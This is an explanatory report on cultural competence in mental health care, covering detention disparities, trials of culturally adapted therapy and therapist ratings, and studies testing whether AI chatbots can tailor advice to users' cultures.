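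The first two rows come from editions of Ethnicity facts and figures' *Detentions under the Mental Health Act*, a government page. The 2023–24 row comes from Manchester Metropolitan University, and the latest from NHS Digital's *Mental Health Act Statistics, Annual Figures, 2024-25* (2025). According to the government page, changing population figures partly explain the lower rates in 2022–23, so the disparity is much clearer than any trend. NHS Digital's *Mental Health Act Statistics, Annual Figures, 2025-26* reports 56,461 new detentions across all ethnicities, 7.1% more than the year before, though some providers sent incomplete data or none.

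The rates for smaller groups may be misleading. In 2024–25, the rate for people from "any other Black background" was 780.3, twelve times the White British rate. An older edition of Ethnicity facts and figures describes such rates as overestimates, because staff may choose an "other" category when they don't know a patient's specific ethnicity. The rate for Black Caribbean people, which this problem should affect less, was 250.4.

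The disparity continues after people leave hospital. A community treatment order lets a patient live at home but allows clinicians to recall them to hospital. According to *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2024/25*, a report by England's health care regulator, the CQC, Black people were more than eight times as likely as White British people to be under such an order. Manchester Metropolitan University reports that Black men also have longer hospital stays and are three times as likely to experience coercive practices, such as excessive force, during detention.

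### How much of this is cultural misunderstanding?

Mental health records could show the same diagnosis and the same detention for different reasons. Suppose a young Black man tells a psychiatrist that people are following him, and he is diagnosed with schizophrenia and detained. The psychiatrist may not know how often the police stop men in the man's neighbourhood (cultural misunderstanding), or may know this but be quicker to see a Black man as dangerous (bias). An interpreter may have turned a vague feeling into a firm belief (language). The man may have come only when he was desperate because he feared the hospital (mistrust) or couldn't afford time off work (poverty). Years of harassment may have helped to make him ill (discrimination), and he may really have schizophrenia.

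Poverty clearly matters, but it doesn't seem to explain the whole disparity in detention. In 2024–25, the detention rate was 150.3 per 100,000 people in the most deprived areas and 41.4 in the least deprived. Even if every Black person in England had lived in the most deprived areas and faced the average rate there, their rate would have been far below the actual 262.4. But this calculation uses the deprivation of areas, and a person can be much poorer than their neighbours.

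Cultural distance alone also explains detention rates poorly. In 2022–23, the rates for Chinese people (52) and Indian people (55) were below the White British rate (63). If psychiatrists detained people mainly because they misunderstood unfamiliar customs, both groups should have had higher rates. Their low rates may partly mean that ill people in these groups do not reach services at all.

The evidence for misunderstanding is stronger where clinicians rely on what patients say about themselves. Van der Ven and colleagues describe a study of a psychosis screening questionnaire in which Black participants who were not at high risk rated their symptoms at least as severely as high-risk Black and White participants did. The same score therefore indicated different levels of risk in different people, and a clinician who relied on the score alone would have misjudged many of them.

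Cultural misunderstanding can also cause a clinician to miss an illness. Faber, Khanna Roy and colleagues (2023), in *The weaponization of medicine*, describe a Liberian American woman who panicked and ran when police approached her in a car park in 2018. A forensic psychologist missed her serious mental illness, although she had been in hospital with psychosis before. A later, culturally informed assessment found schizophrenia and a mild intellectual disability, but she spent nearly a year in jail before the court agreed to release her. The first psychologist may have been careless, though, since the woman's medical history should have been enough of a clue.

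Faber and colleagues put more weight on bias. They argue that white clinicians may feel less empathy for Black patients, and so see a sad patient as angry or a frightened one as paranoid. The experiments they describe mostly measured how people react to seeing someone of another race in pain, which is quite different from a psychiatric interview. The study with blinded ratings is stronger evidence, but it can't show whether the clinicians were prejudiced or just didn't recognize how their patients expressed low mood.

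Discrimination could produce a disparity even if every diagnosis were correct, because the stress of racism may increase the risk of psychosis. A psychiatrist who understood every patient's culture perfectly would then still diagnose schizophrenia more often in Black patients. Mistrust can also increase detentions, even when staff understand their patients. A man who saw staff pin his brother to the floor has good reason to avoid that hospital, and he may not return until the police bring him.

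The screening scores are therefore the clearest evidence of cultural incompetence, followed, less certainly, by the poorer recovery of Asian patients in talking therapy. The detention figures are much more dramatic but weaker evidence. They also have little relevance to chatbots, which can't detain anyone. Misinterpreting what people say about their distress is more relevant, since a chatbot usually has only the user's words to go on.

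### What patients and professionals ask for

Stepanova and colleagues asked 66 people in the UK what culturally competent mental health services should involve. The panel had 34 service users from ethnic minorities, three carers, three public advisers and 26 health professionals. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which participants rate a list of statements, see how the group answered, and then rate some of the statements again. Forty-six statements passed, meaning that at least 70% of participants rated each one's importance at 7 or more out of 9.

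The panel wanted more than courses for therapists. Some of the statements that passed are below.

| Statement (shortened) | Rated important |
|---|---|
| Train practitioners to discuss culture and religion, and to accept that racism can be traumatic | 93% |
| Work with patients and their families in their community | 92% |
| Offer an advocate who knows the patient's cultural needs and the UK system | 91% |
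| Build close, trusting relationships between patients and professionals | 89% |
| Follow up and check regularly on patients | 88% |
| Give GPs and receptionists cultural training | 83% |
| Provide more interpreters | 79% |
| Allow for patients who refuse medication for cultural or religious reasons | 77% |

In a later workshop, participants described interpreters who did not understand mental health terms and caused distress by miscommunicating. A service could therefore provide an interpreter for every appointment and still misunderstand its patients.

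Some of these wishes are hard to combine. The panel strongly favoured working with families, but 88% also rated as important the statement that it is very difficult to speak to one's family or community about mental health problems. A therapist who phones a patient's mother in an effort to be culturally competent could reveal what the patient was trying to hide, so the therapist needs to ask the patient first.

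Asking patients about their culture can also burden them. Eighty percent of the panel considered it important that constantly explaining one's culture to professionals is exhausting. Cultural humility can make this worse, because a patient who sees a new clinician every month may have to give the same explanation each time. Seeing the same clinician, or one with a good record of what the patient has already explained, would reduce that burden. Young adults in the American chatbot workshop similarly complained about repeating themselves to ChatGPT.

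The study measured what people consider important and did not test what works. For example, 84% rated as important the statement that a lack of professionals from a similar background is a barrier to care, but only outcome studies can show whether ethnic matching helps patients recover. Some of the 46 statements, such as that mental illness feels isolating, describe a problem without proposing a remedy. No service user on the panel was under 26, although young adults have the highest detention rates.

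Services may also be slow to act on such a list. NHS mental health providers already have to follow the Patient and Carer Race Equality Framework, which requires them to work with patients and carers to reduce racial inequalities. Yet staff in three out of four services that the regulator visited had not heard of the framework, according to About Manchester's *People waiting too long for mental healthcare and becoming more ill*.

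## Whether culturally competent care improves outcomes

Culturally competent care may not improve patients' symptoms even when they ask for it, so researchers compare symptoms after different kinds of treatment. Most of this research concerns cultural adaptation, which means changing the language, examples, goals or delivery of a treatment to fit a particular group. For example, a therapist might hold sessions in Urdu, invite a patient's brother to one, or help the patient work towards hosting her relatives again.

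Soto, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Cultural Adaptations and Therapist Multicultural Competence*, combined 99 studies of culturally adapted treatments and found an average benefit of d = 0.50. Successful trials are more likely to be published than failed ones, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.35, which is conventionally between a small and a medium effect.

Results vary by condition. Wakif, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, pooled 16 randomized trials of adapted cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change habits that keep their problems going. The table gives the improvement as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d adjusted for small samples. When the likely range includes zero, chance could explain the result.

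| Outcome | Trials | Improvement | Likely range | After allowing for unpublished trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10 | 0.86 | 0.07 to 1.66 | 0.86 |
| Bodily symptoms | 3 | 0.89 | 0.16 to 1.61 | 0.89 |
| Managing emotions | 4 | 1.50 | 0.72 to 2.28 | 0.92 |
| Depression | 14 | 0.59 | −0.04 to 1.23 | 0.34 |
| Post-traumatic stress | 8 | 0.66 | −0.61 to 1.94 | 0.21 |
| Stress and distress | 5 | 1.49 | −0.15 to 3.13 | 1.18 |

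Adapted CBT may still work for depression despite this result. *The methods and outcomes of cultural adaptations of psychological treatments*, an earlier analysis of 16 studies, put the benefit for depression at 0.72, with a likely range of 0.49 to 0.94. The newer estimate is fairly close to this but much less certain, because its trials' results vary so widely. About 96% of the variation in their depression results reflects real differences between the trials, such as who took part and how therapists changed the treatment, so the average is a poor guide to how well any one adapted therapy will work.

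The evidence also seems to come from fewer people than the 4,787 participants Wakif and colleagues report, because that total appears to count most people several times, once for each outcome. The numbers of people analysed for the separate outcomes add up to 4,751, and the 14 trials that measured depression had only 1,582 participants in total. The finding on bodily symptoms comes from 181 people. Another 21 trials qualified for the analysis but did not report usable statistics, and the search for trials ended in October 2022.

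### The choice of comparison

Suppose anxiety scores fall by two points among people on a waiting list, by seven with standard therapy and by eight with adapted therapy. A trial comparing adapted therapy with the waiting list would show a benefit of six points, but only one point would come from the adaptation. The other five would come from having therapy at all.

Of the 16 trials that Wakif and colleagues pooled, seven compared adapted CBT with usual care and five with a waiting list. Only four compared it with another active treatment, such as muscle relaxation, befriending or standard CBT. The anxiety result therefore gives a Cambodian refugee, for example, a reason to try adapted CBT, but it doesn't show that standard CBT would help her less.

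*A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions* (Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues, 2016) includes a separate analysis of trials that compared an adapted treatment with the same treatment unadapted. Only 13% of its 78 studies, or about ten, made this comparison. Overall, the adapted versions worked better, with a medium effect size of 0.52. The treatments in these trials varied widely, from family therapy for Latino teenagers to exposure therapy for East Asian Americans with phobias. Hall and colleagues also found signs of publication bias across the full set of studies, and they give no corrected figure for the direct comparisons.

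The 0.52 benefit over unadapted treatment looks high beside Hall and colleagues' other results. Adapted treatments did better by 0.45 to 0.81, depending on the type of comparison. If they beat no treatment by at most 0.81 and unadapted treatment by 0.52, then unadapted treatment is at most about 0.29 better than no treatment. This subtraction is rough because the figures come from different trials, and standard therapy may suit these patients badly. But Hall and colleagues write that there is no evidence that unadapted treatments are ineffective for diverse ethnic groups.

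Other direct comparisons point to a smaller benefit. Cabassa and Baumann (2013), in *A two-way street*, summarize a 2011 analysis by Benish and colleagues that found an advantage of 0.32 for adapted over unadapted psychotherapy, though the two groups did not always receive the same kind of therapy. Healey, Stager and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural adaptations to augment health and mental health services*, accepted only studies in which the adaptation was the sole difference between the groups. They found 31, mostly about prevention, such as eating more fruit or giving up smoking. Seventeen reported at least one significant benefit, but such studies often measure several outcomes, which makes it easier to find one benefit, and some results favoured the standard version.

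An adaptation can also make a treatment worse. If a therapist replaces between-session exercises with family discussions, she may remove the part that was working. *Systemic Intervention Through Relational Savoring*, an article on therapy with Asian American families, raises this possibility and notes that only a handful of studies have found adapted CBT more effective than standard CBT.

### Happier clients, similar symptoms

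*Feasibility and Acceptability of Online Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* (Naeem, Husain and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few randomized trials that directly compare standard and culturally adapted CBT. The researchers assigned 146 Canadians of South Asian origin with depression or anxiety to 8 to 12 online sessions of one or the other. To adapt the treatment manual, they had interviewed 42 patients, relatives, professionals and community leaders. They followed a framework that covers topics including how patients explain their illness, how far to involve the family, and religious ways of coping.

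| Average score | Adapted CBT | Standard CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the service | 140.8 | 126.7 |
| Client's rating of the working relationship | 219.7 | 208.2 |
| Depression before treatment | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Depression at 36 weeks | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Anxiety before treatment | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Anxiety at 36 weeks | 9.7 | 9.8 |

Clients were clearly more satisfied with the adapted version (d of about 0.58), but both groups improved greatly and by almost the same amount.

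Naeem and colleagues conclude that adapted CBT is as effective as standard CBT, but their trial was too small to establish that. They designed it to detect a difference in depression of 0.68, almost twice the corrected average benefit that Soto and colleagues found for adapted treatments in general. The participants may also have needed an adapted treatment less than many other South Asian Canadians do. Their average age was 31, nearly half were born in Canada, most had a degree or college education, and all sessions were in English.

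The higher satisfaction may not be due to the manual either. Only three therapists delivered each version, and those who delivered the adapted one received extra training and supervision in cultural sensitivity. Clients may have liked those three therapists more.

### Which changes help

Adapting a treatment can range from translating a leaflet to rethinking what the treatment is for. In the Benish analysis, therapy worked better when therapists adapted it to the client's explanation of the illness. For example, a man who believes his exhaustion is a punishment for neglecting his parents may not see the point of recording his negative thoughts until the therapist connects the exercise with that belief. Treatments designed for one cultural group have also done better than those offered to mixed groups. But these patterns come from comparing different studies, which also differ in other ways.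 Beck Institute's *Culturally Adapted CBT Shows Superior Outcomes for Depression and Anxiety* reports on a favourable 2026 review of reviews but calls for research into which adaptations matter most.

A therapist can also adapt treatment to a culture the client does not feel part of. Dinos (2015), in *Culturally adapted mental healthcare*, warns that therapists may alienate clients by treating clients' ethnic group as their main identity. A gay asylum seeker, for instance, may struggle more with his immigration status and sexuality than with anything covered in a manual for people from his country.

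Dinos gives a good example of asking people what they need before adapting their care. A team wanted to adapt a mindfulness course for African American women with post-traumatic stress who had been in abusive relationships. In interviews and focus groups, the women talked about low incomes, childcare, trauma, the stigma of mental illness and having no space at home to practise. Race itself did not seem to be a theme the course needed to cover. The team shortened the sessions and arranged childcare. A designer who started from a list of African American cultural traits might have missed both changes.

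### Therapists' ratings and clients' ratings

A therapist can misunderstand a client even with a well-adapted manual, so researchers also study therapists' cultural competence. They usually measure it by having the therapist or the client fill in a questionnaire.

The measured link between therapists' cultural competence and treatment outcomes depends very much on who rates the competence. Across 15 studies, Soto and colleagues found that clients' ratings of their therapist's cultural competence correlated with outcome at 0.38, while therapists' ratings of themselves correlated at only 0.06. Clients' ratings therefore shared about 14% of their variation with outcomes, and therapists' ratings less than 1%.

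A therapist's confidence in her own cultural competence is almost no help in predicting whether her clients get better. Therapists may rate themselves generously because they know what a good therapist is supposed to say. They may also be unable to see their own mistakes. For example, a counsellor who doesn't know that a client's silence was a polite refusal will remember the session as a success.

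The evidence for clients' ratings is stronger but still mixed. *A meta-analysis of multicultural competencies and psychotherapy process and outcome* (2015) combined 18 studies and found a correlation of 0.29 between competence ratings and therapy outcomes. The ratings correlated much more strongly, at 0.75, with clients' opinions of the therapy, such as their satisfaction and how well they worked with the therapist. Published studies reported much larger correlations than unpublished dissertations (0.67 against 0.28, across all measures), so the true figures may be lower.

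In a doctoral dissertation, *A longitudinal assessment of therapist multicultural competence process and outcome*, Pace (2018) followed 1,458 clients of 35 therapists at a university counselling centre and found almost no relationship between clients' ratings of their therapist's multicultural competence and the clients' outcomes. Clients' satisfaction and their ratings of the working relationship did predict outcomes.

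### The study of counsellors and their clients

If some therapists are more culturally competent than others, and competence helps, the clients of highly rated therapists should improve more on average. *A Dyadic Study of Multicultural Counseling Competence* (Dillon, Odera and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 24 counsellors and 133 clients of color at an American university. Clients reported their well-being at the first and fourth sessions, and rated their counsellor's competence at the fourth.

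Clients did not improve more when their counsellor had a higher average rating from clients or a higher self-rating. Counsellors' self-ratings also had no clear relation to their clients' ratings (r = 0.09). But among clients of the same counsellor, those who rated the counsellor higher tended to improve more.

These findings may seem contradictory, but an invented example shows how they fit together. Two counsellors have three clients each.

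| Client | Rating of counsellor | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor A, first client | 5.0 | 1 |
| Counsellor A, second client | 5.5 | 2 |
| Counsellor A, third client | 6.0 | 3 |
| Counsellor B, first client | 4.0 | 1 |
| Counsellor B, second client | 4.5 | 2 |
| Counsellor B, third client | 5.0 | 3 |

Clients rate A one point higher than B on average, but both counsellors' clients improve by an average of two points, so a new client would gain nothing by seeing A instead of B. Within each counsellor's caseload, though, clients who give higher ratings improve more. A researcher who pooled all six clients without accounting for who treated them would find a correlation of 0.63 between ratings and improvement, and might wrongly conclude that A is the better counsellor.

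The study is a weak test of whether some counsellors are better than others. It included only 24 counsellors, and differences between them accounted for just 3.5% of the variation in clients' ratings, so there was little difference to analyse. Nearly all clients were pleased, with an average rating of 5.37 out of 6. The study excluded clients who left before the fourth session, some of whom may have left because their counsellor misunderstood them. By the fourth session, well-being had risen only from 36.0 to 37.7 on a scale from 10 to 70, so a longer study might have found something different.

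### What a high rating means

Feeling understood may help people get better. A woman who thinks her counsellor understands families like hers may mention that her mother-in-law controls the household money, which she would otherwise have kept to herself. The counsellor can then give her more useful help. If so, a counsellor's competence would depend partly on the client, which could explain why different people rate the same counsellor differently.

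Clients' improvement may instead affect how they rate their counsellor's cultural competence. A client who has slept well for two weeks is likely to think better of her counsellor in every respect, including cultural competence. Dillon and colleagues can't rule this out because clients reported both their own well-being and their counsellor's competence at the same session.

The rating may also mostly reflect how the client feels about the relationship. The correlation of 0.75 means that ratings of competence share more than half their variation with ratings of measures such as satisfaction and rapport. People who like their therapist may give high marks for whatever the questionnaire asks about. Some of its items are hard for a client to judge. One statement in the Dillon study reads, "My counselor understands the current sociopolitical system and its impact on me." A client who agrees may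 mean little more than that the counsellor is kind and listens well.

All of these explanations could be partly right, but the last has the most support. In Pace's much larger sample, the quality of the relationship predicted outcomes, but the competence ratings did not. If clients were detecting a separate cultural skill that helped them improve, we would expect the ratings to predict outcomes too.

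In a better study, trained observers from the client's own background would rate recordings of early sessions, and researchers would then follow the client's symptoms for several months. The observers would not know who later improved, and they would be less likely to confuse warmth with understanding. Dillon and colleagues knew of no study that had compared observers' ratings of competence with the results of real treatment.

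### Therapists from the same background

Ethnic matching, or pairing a client with a therapist of the same ethnic or racial group, is a simpler approach. *A Review of Reviews Assessing Patient–Provider Racial and Ethnic Concordance* (Jackson, Apilado and Koehlmoos, 2025) examined ten reviews on the subject. The largest, by Cabral and Smith, covered 154 studies and found that treatment outcomes were much the same whether or not client and therapist matched.

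Black clients were a partial exception, because matching had its largest effects on their preferences, opinions of the therapist and outcomes. Another review in the set found that matching reduced drop-out, especially among adolescents. But a review of only Black and white clients found no significant effect on how long they stayed in treatment or how well they functioned afterwards.

Jackson and colleagues rated six of the ten reviews as low or critically low in quality, and none included randomized trials. Clients who saw a matched therapist may have looked for one, and people who do that may be more determined to finish treatment. The benefit for Black clients is therefore plausible but uncertain.

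People can want a matched therapist and yet do no better with one, perhaps because ethnic categories are so broad. A Black therapist from a wealthy family in Atlanta may know very little about the family of a Somali refugee. Clients may also want a matched therapist for reasons other than cultural knowledge. A Black client who expects discrimination may find it easier to trust a Black therapist from the start. This would help explain why matching seems to matter more to Black clients, although the reviews do not establish that this is the reason.

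### Training the therapists

Most services can't offer every client a matched therapist, so many train the staff they have. Few studies have tested whether this helps patients. Healey and colleagues looked for studies of changes to treatments or to professionals' behaviour, but none of the 31 studies that met their standards tested a change in professionals' behaviour. They also cite an earlier review of training that found no studies with equivalent control groups.

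Jackson and colleagues go further and write that research does not support any specific training in cultural competence. Their source is a review of therapists' characteristics in group and family therapy, a narrow basis for such a broad statement. A lack of evidence that training works is also not evidence that it fails. The case of the nurse who dismissed her patient's pain shows that a bad course can do harm, but one case is not enough to judge the average course.

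Many courses could end with a questionnaire about how competent the participants now feel. Higher scores would be almost no evidence that patients had benefited, because the correlation between therapists' ratings of themselves and their clients' outcomes is only 0.06. A clinic could find out more by training half its therapists, chosen at random, and comparing the symptoms of both groups' patients, including those who dropped out. The Canadian trial could not isolate the effect of training, because the therapists with the extra training also used a different manual.

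### What carries over to AI

A company can claim that its chatbot understands users' cultures, and the chatbot can generate the same claim. Therapists' opinions of their own competence barely predicted client outcomes, even though therapists have professional training and meet their clients. There is no reason to give a chatbot's claim more weight, especially since a developer can produce it by adding a sentence to the model's instructions.

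Users' opinions are more informative but easy to misread. In the seven-country survey, users rated how well a chatbot understood their cultural context, much as clients rate their therapists. If the two kinds of ratings work similarly, the survey may largely measure whether people found the chatbot pleasant and helpful. A company that adds cultural features and sees satisfaction rise has learned that its users are more satisfied, as Naeem and colleagues learned about their clients. It would still have to check whether the advice had improved.

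Feeling understood may help more in therapy than in advice. A lonely man may become less depressed partly because his therapist seems to understand him, even if the therapist is wrong about a custom. But a woman who asks a chatbot whether to tell her in-laws about a new job needs an answer that accounts for how they will react. If the chatbot misjudges their reaction, feeling understood won't prevent the quarrel, and it may make her more likely to follow the advice. Therapy trials can't show how often this happens, because they measure symptoms rather than whether advice suited a client's family.

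Self-help programs resemble AI advice more closely because no therapist is present to correct misunderstandings. *Effect of Cultural Adaptation of a Smartphone-Based Self-Help Programme* (Heim, Burchert and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of an app for distressed Albanian speakers in Switzerland and Germany. Both were carefully translated, but one also used Albanian expressions for distress, explained the treatment in terms of local beliefs about suffering, and asked users how their recovery would benefit their family.

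Hardly anyone used either version for long. Of 222 participants, only five in one group and six in the other finished the third of five sessions, and only 18 completed the final questionnaires. The trial therefore can't show whether the deeper adaptation relieved distress, but the adaptation clearly did not keep people using the app. An earlier version of the program had worked in Lebanon, where helpers contacted each user every week. In the Albanian trial, helpers only answered questions, which may be one reason so many people gave up.

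*Culturally adapting internet- and mobile-based health promotion interventions*, a meta-analysis of similar programs, concludes in its full title that adaptation "might not be worth the effort". It also notes that the studies rarely described their adaptations properly, so poor adaptation may explain the result. These programs offered a fixed course, whereas a chatbot can answer a user's own questions, so people may be much more willing to keep using it.

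Some protections for therapy clients have no clear equivalent in chatbots. A therapist who suggests a frank talk with a client's father will usually hear the following week how it went. If it went badly, she can help repair the damage and give different advice next time. A chatbot receives this feedback only if the user comes back and reports it. Therapists also generally need a licence, which they can lose, and many have a supervisor. In the Canadian trial, one psychiatrist supervised all six therapists every week. A user whose family stops speaking to him after he follows a chatbot's advice has no comparable professional body to complain to.

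A therapist's mistakes also affect relatively few people, because even a busy therapist sees a limited number of clients in a year. In the Dillon study, counsellors had fewer than six clients each on average. If a widely used model's advice is wrongly based on the assumption that adult children should make their own decisions about marriage, everyone who asks may get advice with the same fault. But the developer can test the model on thousands of family disputes before release and correct the fault for all users at once, which no clinic can do with its therapists.

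## Tests of ways to make AI advice fit the user

The easiest way to adapt a chatbot to a culture is cultural prompting, which takes only a sentence naming the user's country or culture. It takes more work to have local psychologists write examples for the model to imitate, have the chatbot ask users about their families, or retrain the model on local data. Researchers have tested several of these remedies, but none of the tests followed people who acted on the advice.

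### Naming the user's country

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, gave cultural prompting an early large test. They put the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to five of OpenAI's GPT models. The models answered first as "an average human being" and then as someone born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. The researchers measured how far each set of answers fell from the country's real position on the map:

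distance = √(gap on the first axis² + gap on the second axis²)

For GPT-4o, cultural prompting cut the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and improved the match for 71% of countries. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and Switzerland's from 0.45 to 2.48. GPT-4o's ordinary answers already nearly matched the Finnish average, so the prompt moved them away from it. Taiwan's distance also rose, from 2.40 to 3.94, although GPT-4o had not matched it well to begin with. A developer who added the user's country to every prompt would therefore improve the match for some users and worsen it for others. It would make more sense to test each country and use the prompt only where it helps.

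Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, repeated the exercise with eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, using Hofstede's questionnaire and six countries. Seven of the eight moved closer to the target countries overall. DeepSeek V3.1's total distance fell by 24% (Luther and Brown give 31%, which doesn't match their own totals). The eighth, Llama 3.1, moved further away from five of the six countries. Asking for French answers, however, increased the models' total distance from France by 14%, and all eight answered more like Americans than like the French.

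Developers can also have software search for a better prompt. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with open models, and the automated prompts beat handwritten ones in most settings. But the software was set to bring the models' answers closer to survey answers, and a prompt that does this for Jordan may do little to improve the advice a Jordanian gets about a quarrel with his brother. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's survey answers predict how it behaves in everyday conversations. In the ten-country audit, naming the country did change the advice, but nobody asked people in those countries whether the new advice was better.

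### Advice from an imaginary native speaker

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested cultural prompting on advice. They put 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language forum to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They covered 13 languages, with English as the baseline. For each of the other 12, the models answered translated questions in that language, and the researchers translated the answers back into English. The models also answered the English questions in English as a "native speaker" of that language.

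In the Korean example, someone's boyfriend says "I didn't mean to" whenever he gets feedback, and GPT-5.5 suggested what to say to him. The answer written in Korean accepts that he meant no harm, explains that the problem is the effect of what he did, and adds, "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack". The English answer from the Korean persona also accepts that he meant no harm, but tells him to stop defending himself and says, "I'm asking you to take responsibility."

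Both answers raise the problem with him directly, so they differ mostly in how they treat him. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave the Korean answer 5 out of 5 and the persona answer 3 for social attunement, meaning attention to the other person's feelings and to the relationship. The Korean answer also scored higher for problem solving (5 against 3) and for helping the asker see the situation differently (4 against 2).

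Across all 12 languages, the personas used more words about friendship and helping others, and their tone was more positive. But the judge found their advice less concrete and less socially attuned than the answers written in the other languages. The personas also gave less help with planning what to do, especially on questions about friends and work.

In a separate task, the models had to choose one of three courses of action for each problem. Confrontation meant raising the problem directly with the person or with someone in authority. Redirection meant taking a gentler approach, such as finding a mediator or proposing a compromise, and disengagement meant stepping back.

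| How the model answered | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English, with no persona | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| In English, as a native speaker of another language | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| In the other language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |

Compared with ordinary English answers, the persona lowered the rate of confrontation by 1.8 percentage points, about a third of the 5.3-point drop from using the other language. The 3.5-point gap between the two methods is about one question in 29, so for most questions the choice of method would not change the recommended action. The Korean example is also more striking than the average, since the differences in attunement and concreteness were smaller for Korean, Japanese and Chinese than for several European languages.

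Won and Hu found the same main pattern when they reworded the persona, removed poorly translated questions, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge a sample of the answers. Translation could still explain part of the difference in style, because only the answers in other languages were translated back into English.

No Korean speakers judged the answers, which is the larger gap in the evidence. Won and Hu acknowledge that they did not test which version speakers of any of the languages would prefer. A Korean woman might find the softer reply more suitable, or she might think her boyfriend needs the blunt one. The questions also came from an English-language forum, where people may raise different problems than they would in Korean.

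The result matters most for people who ask in English about a family that speaks another language. A Korean American who can't read Korean might get better help if the chatbot wrote its answer in Korean and then translated it into English. Developers should test this before relying on it, because when Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared models with Latin Americans' views on expressing emotion, the models matched those views less well in Spanish than in English.

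### Picking up clues

Few people begin a question by describing their culture, but they often mention things that hint at it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested whether models use such hints. The test deliberately covered an easy subject, units of measurement, where each country has a standard answer. For example, a user who mentions buying a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac should get a temperature in Celsius.

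The best models identified the user's country about 80% of the time from one hint and nearly always from two. They chose the right units much less often, because they needed prompting to combine facts they already had. When the researchers told the models to work out the user's background before answering, the larger ones almost closed this gap.

The same reminder has much less effect on advice. For *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) invented 60 patients from six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese) and gave each a history of 18 conversations with a chatbot. The patients did not name their country, but their habits showed which of their culture's health norms they followed and which they rejected. For instance, one patient might leave decisions to her elders, while another from the same culture makes her own. Each patient then asked 52 real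 questions from health forums.

For each norm that mattered to a patient, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation for how a reply should take it into account. It then judged how many of these recommendations each reply met. The table gives the results for two of the models.

| What the model received | GPT-5.2: norms the patient follows | GPT-5.2: norms the patient rejects | Gemini 2.5 Pro: norms the patient follows | Gemini 2.5 Pro: norms the patient rejects |
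|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3.5% | 47.3% | 2.1% | 38.2% |
| Earlier conversations as well | 6.5% | 51.7% | 4.9% | 45.3% |
| An instruction to look for cultural clues in them | 10.3% | 52.5% | 10.5% | 46.9% |
| A list of the patient's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% | 26.7% | 39.4% |

GPT-5.2 met almost half the recommendations for norms a patient rejects even when it knew nothing about the patient, because ordinary advice already suits someone who ignores the tradition. For norms that patients follow, telling it to look for clues helped a little and giving it the full list helped more, but it still met fewer than a quarter of the recommendations.

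The test may be too strict, because a reply about a child's cough can be sensible without mentioning the role of elders. GPT-5.2 also wrote the patients' earlier conversations and the recommendations, then judged the replies, including its own. In a check of 50 replies, it agreed with two human annotators 64% and 62% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but the gap between the two kinds of norm is wide and consistent across models, so it probably reflects a real weakness.

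The difference between the two studies makes sense because a country determines which temperature scale people use, but not whether a particular patient wants her brother in the room. To give that patient good advice, a model needs information about what she wants and has to work out how her wishes should change the answer.

### Examples from local psychologists

Local professionals can write example answers for a model to follow. For *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic*, Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026) collected 625 accounts of distress in Bangladesh from Facebook groups, a television advice programme and a student questionnaire. Two licensed psychologists wrote replies in Bangla to 188 of them. Three models answered the rest, using some of the psychologists' replies as examples. The researchers also prompted the models to act as a compassionate adviser, to consider Bangladeshi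 family and religious life, and to reflect on the person's feelings and situation before replying.

Another model, Grok 4, scored the replies from 1 to 5 on empathy, cultural appropriateness, clarity and safety. The scores for cultural appropriateness were as follows.

| Model | Simple request | With psychologists' examples | With the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
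| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

The examples alone produced at least half of each model's gain. Faria and colleagues added the reflection, the adviser role and the reminders about Bangladeshi life together, so any of these may have contributed to the rest. The psychologists' replies averaged 4.6, well above the best model's average, but the comparison is approximate because the psychologists and the models answered different cases.

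Grok may have the same blind spots as the models it judged. Faria and colleagues checked its scores by asking psychologists to rate the replies without seeing Grok's scores. Agreement was 0.76 for clarity and 0.66 for cultural appropriateness, where 1 is perfect agreement. It fell to 0.52 for cultural appropriateness in cases of self-destructive thoughts, so Grok was least dependable where a bad reply could do the most harm. The published check covers only replies from the full method, so no human ratings confirm that the method worked better than the simple request.

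Even with the full method, Grok rejected about three in ten replies because their scores were too low. Trained staff, supervised by the psychologists, rewrote these replies, replacing clinical phrases with kinder ones and adding ways of coping that suit life in Bangladesh. An organization could have staff correct a fixed set of leaflets this way, but they couldn't correct each reply from a chatbot that answers within seconds.

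### Therapy exercises adapted by AI

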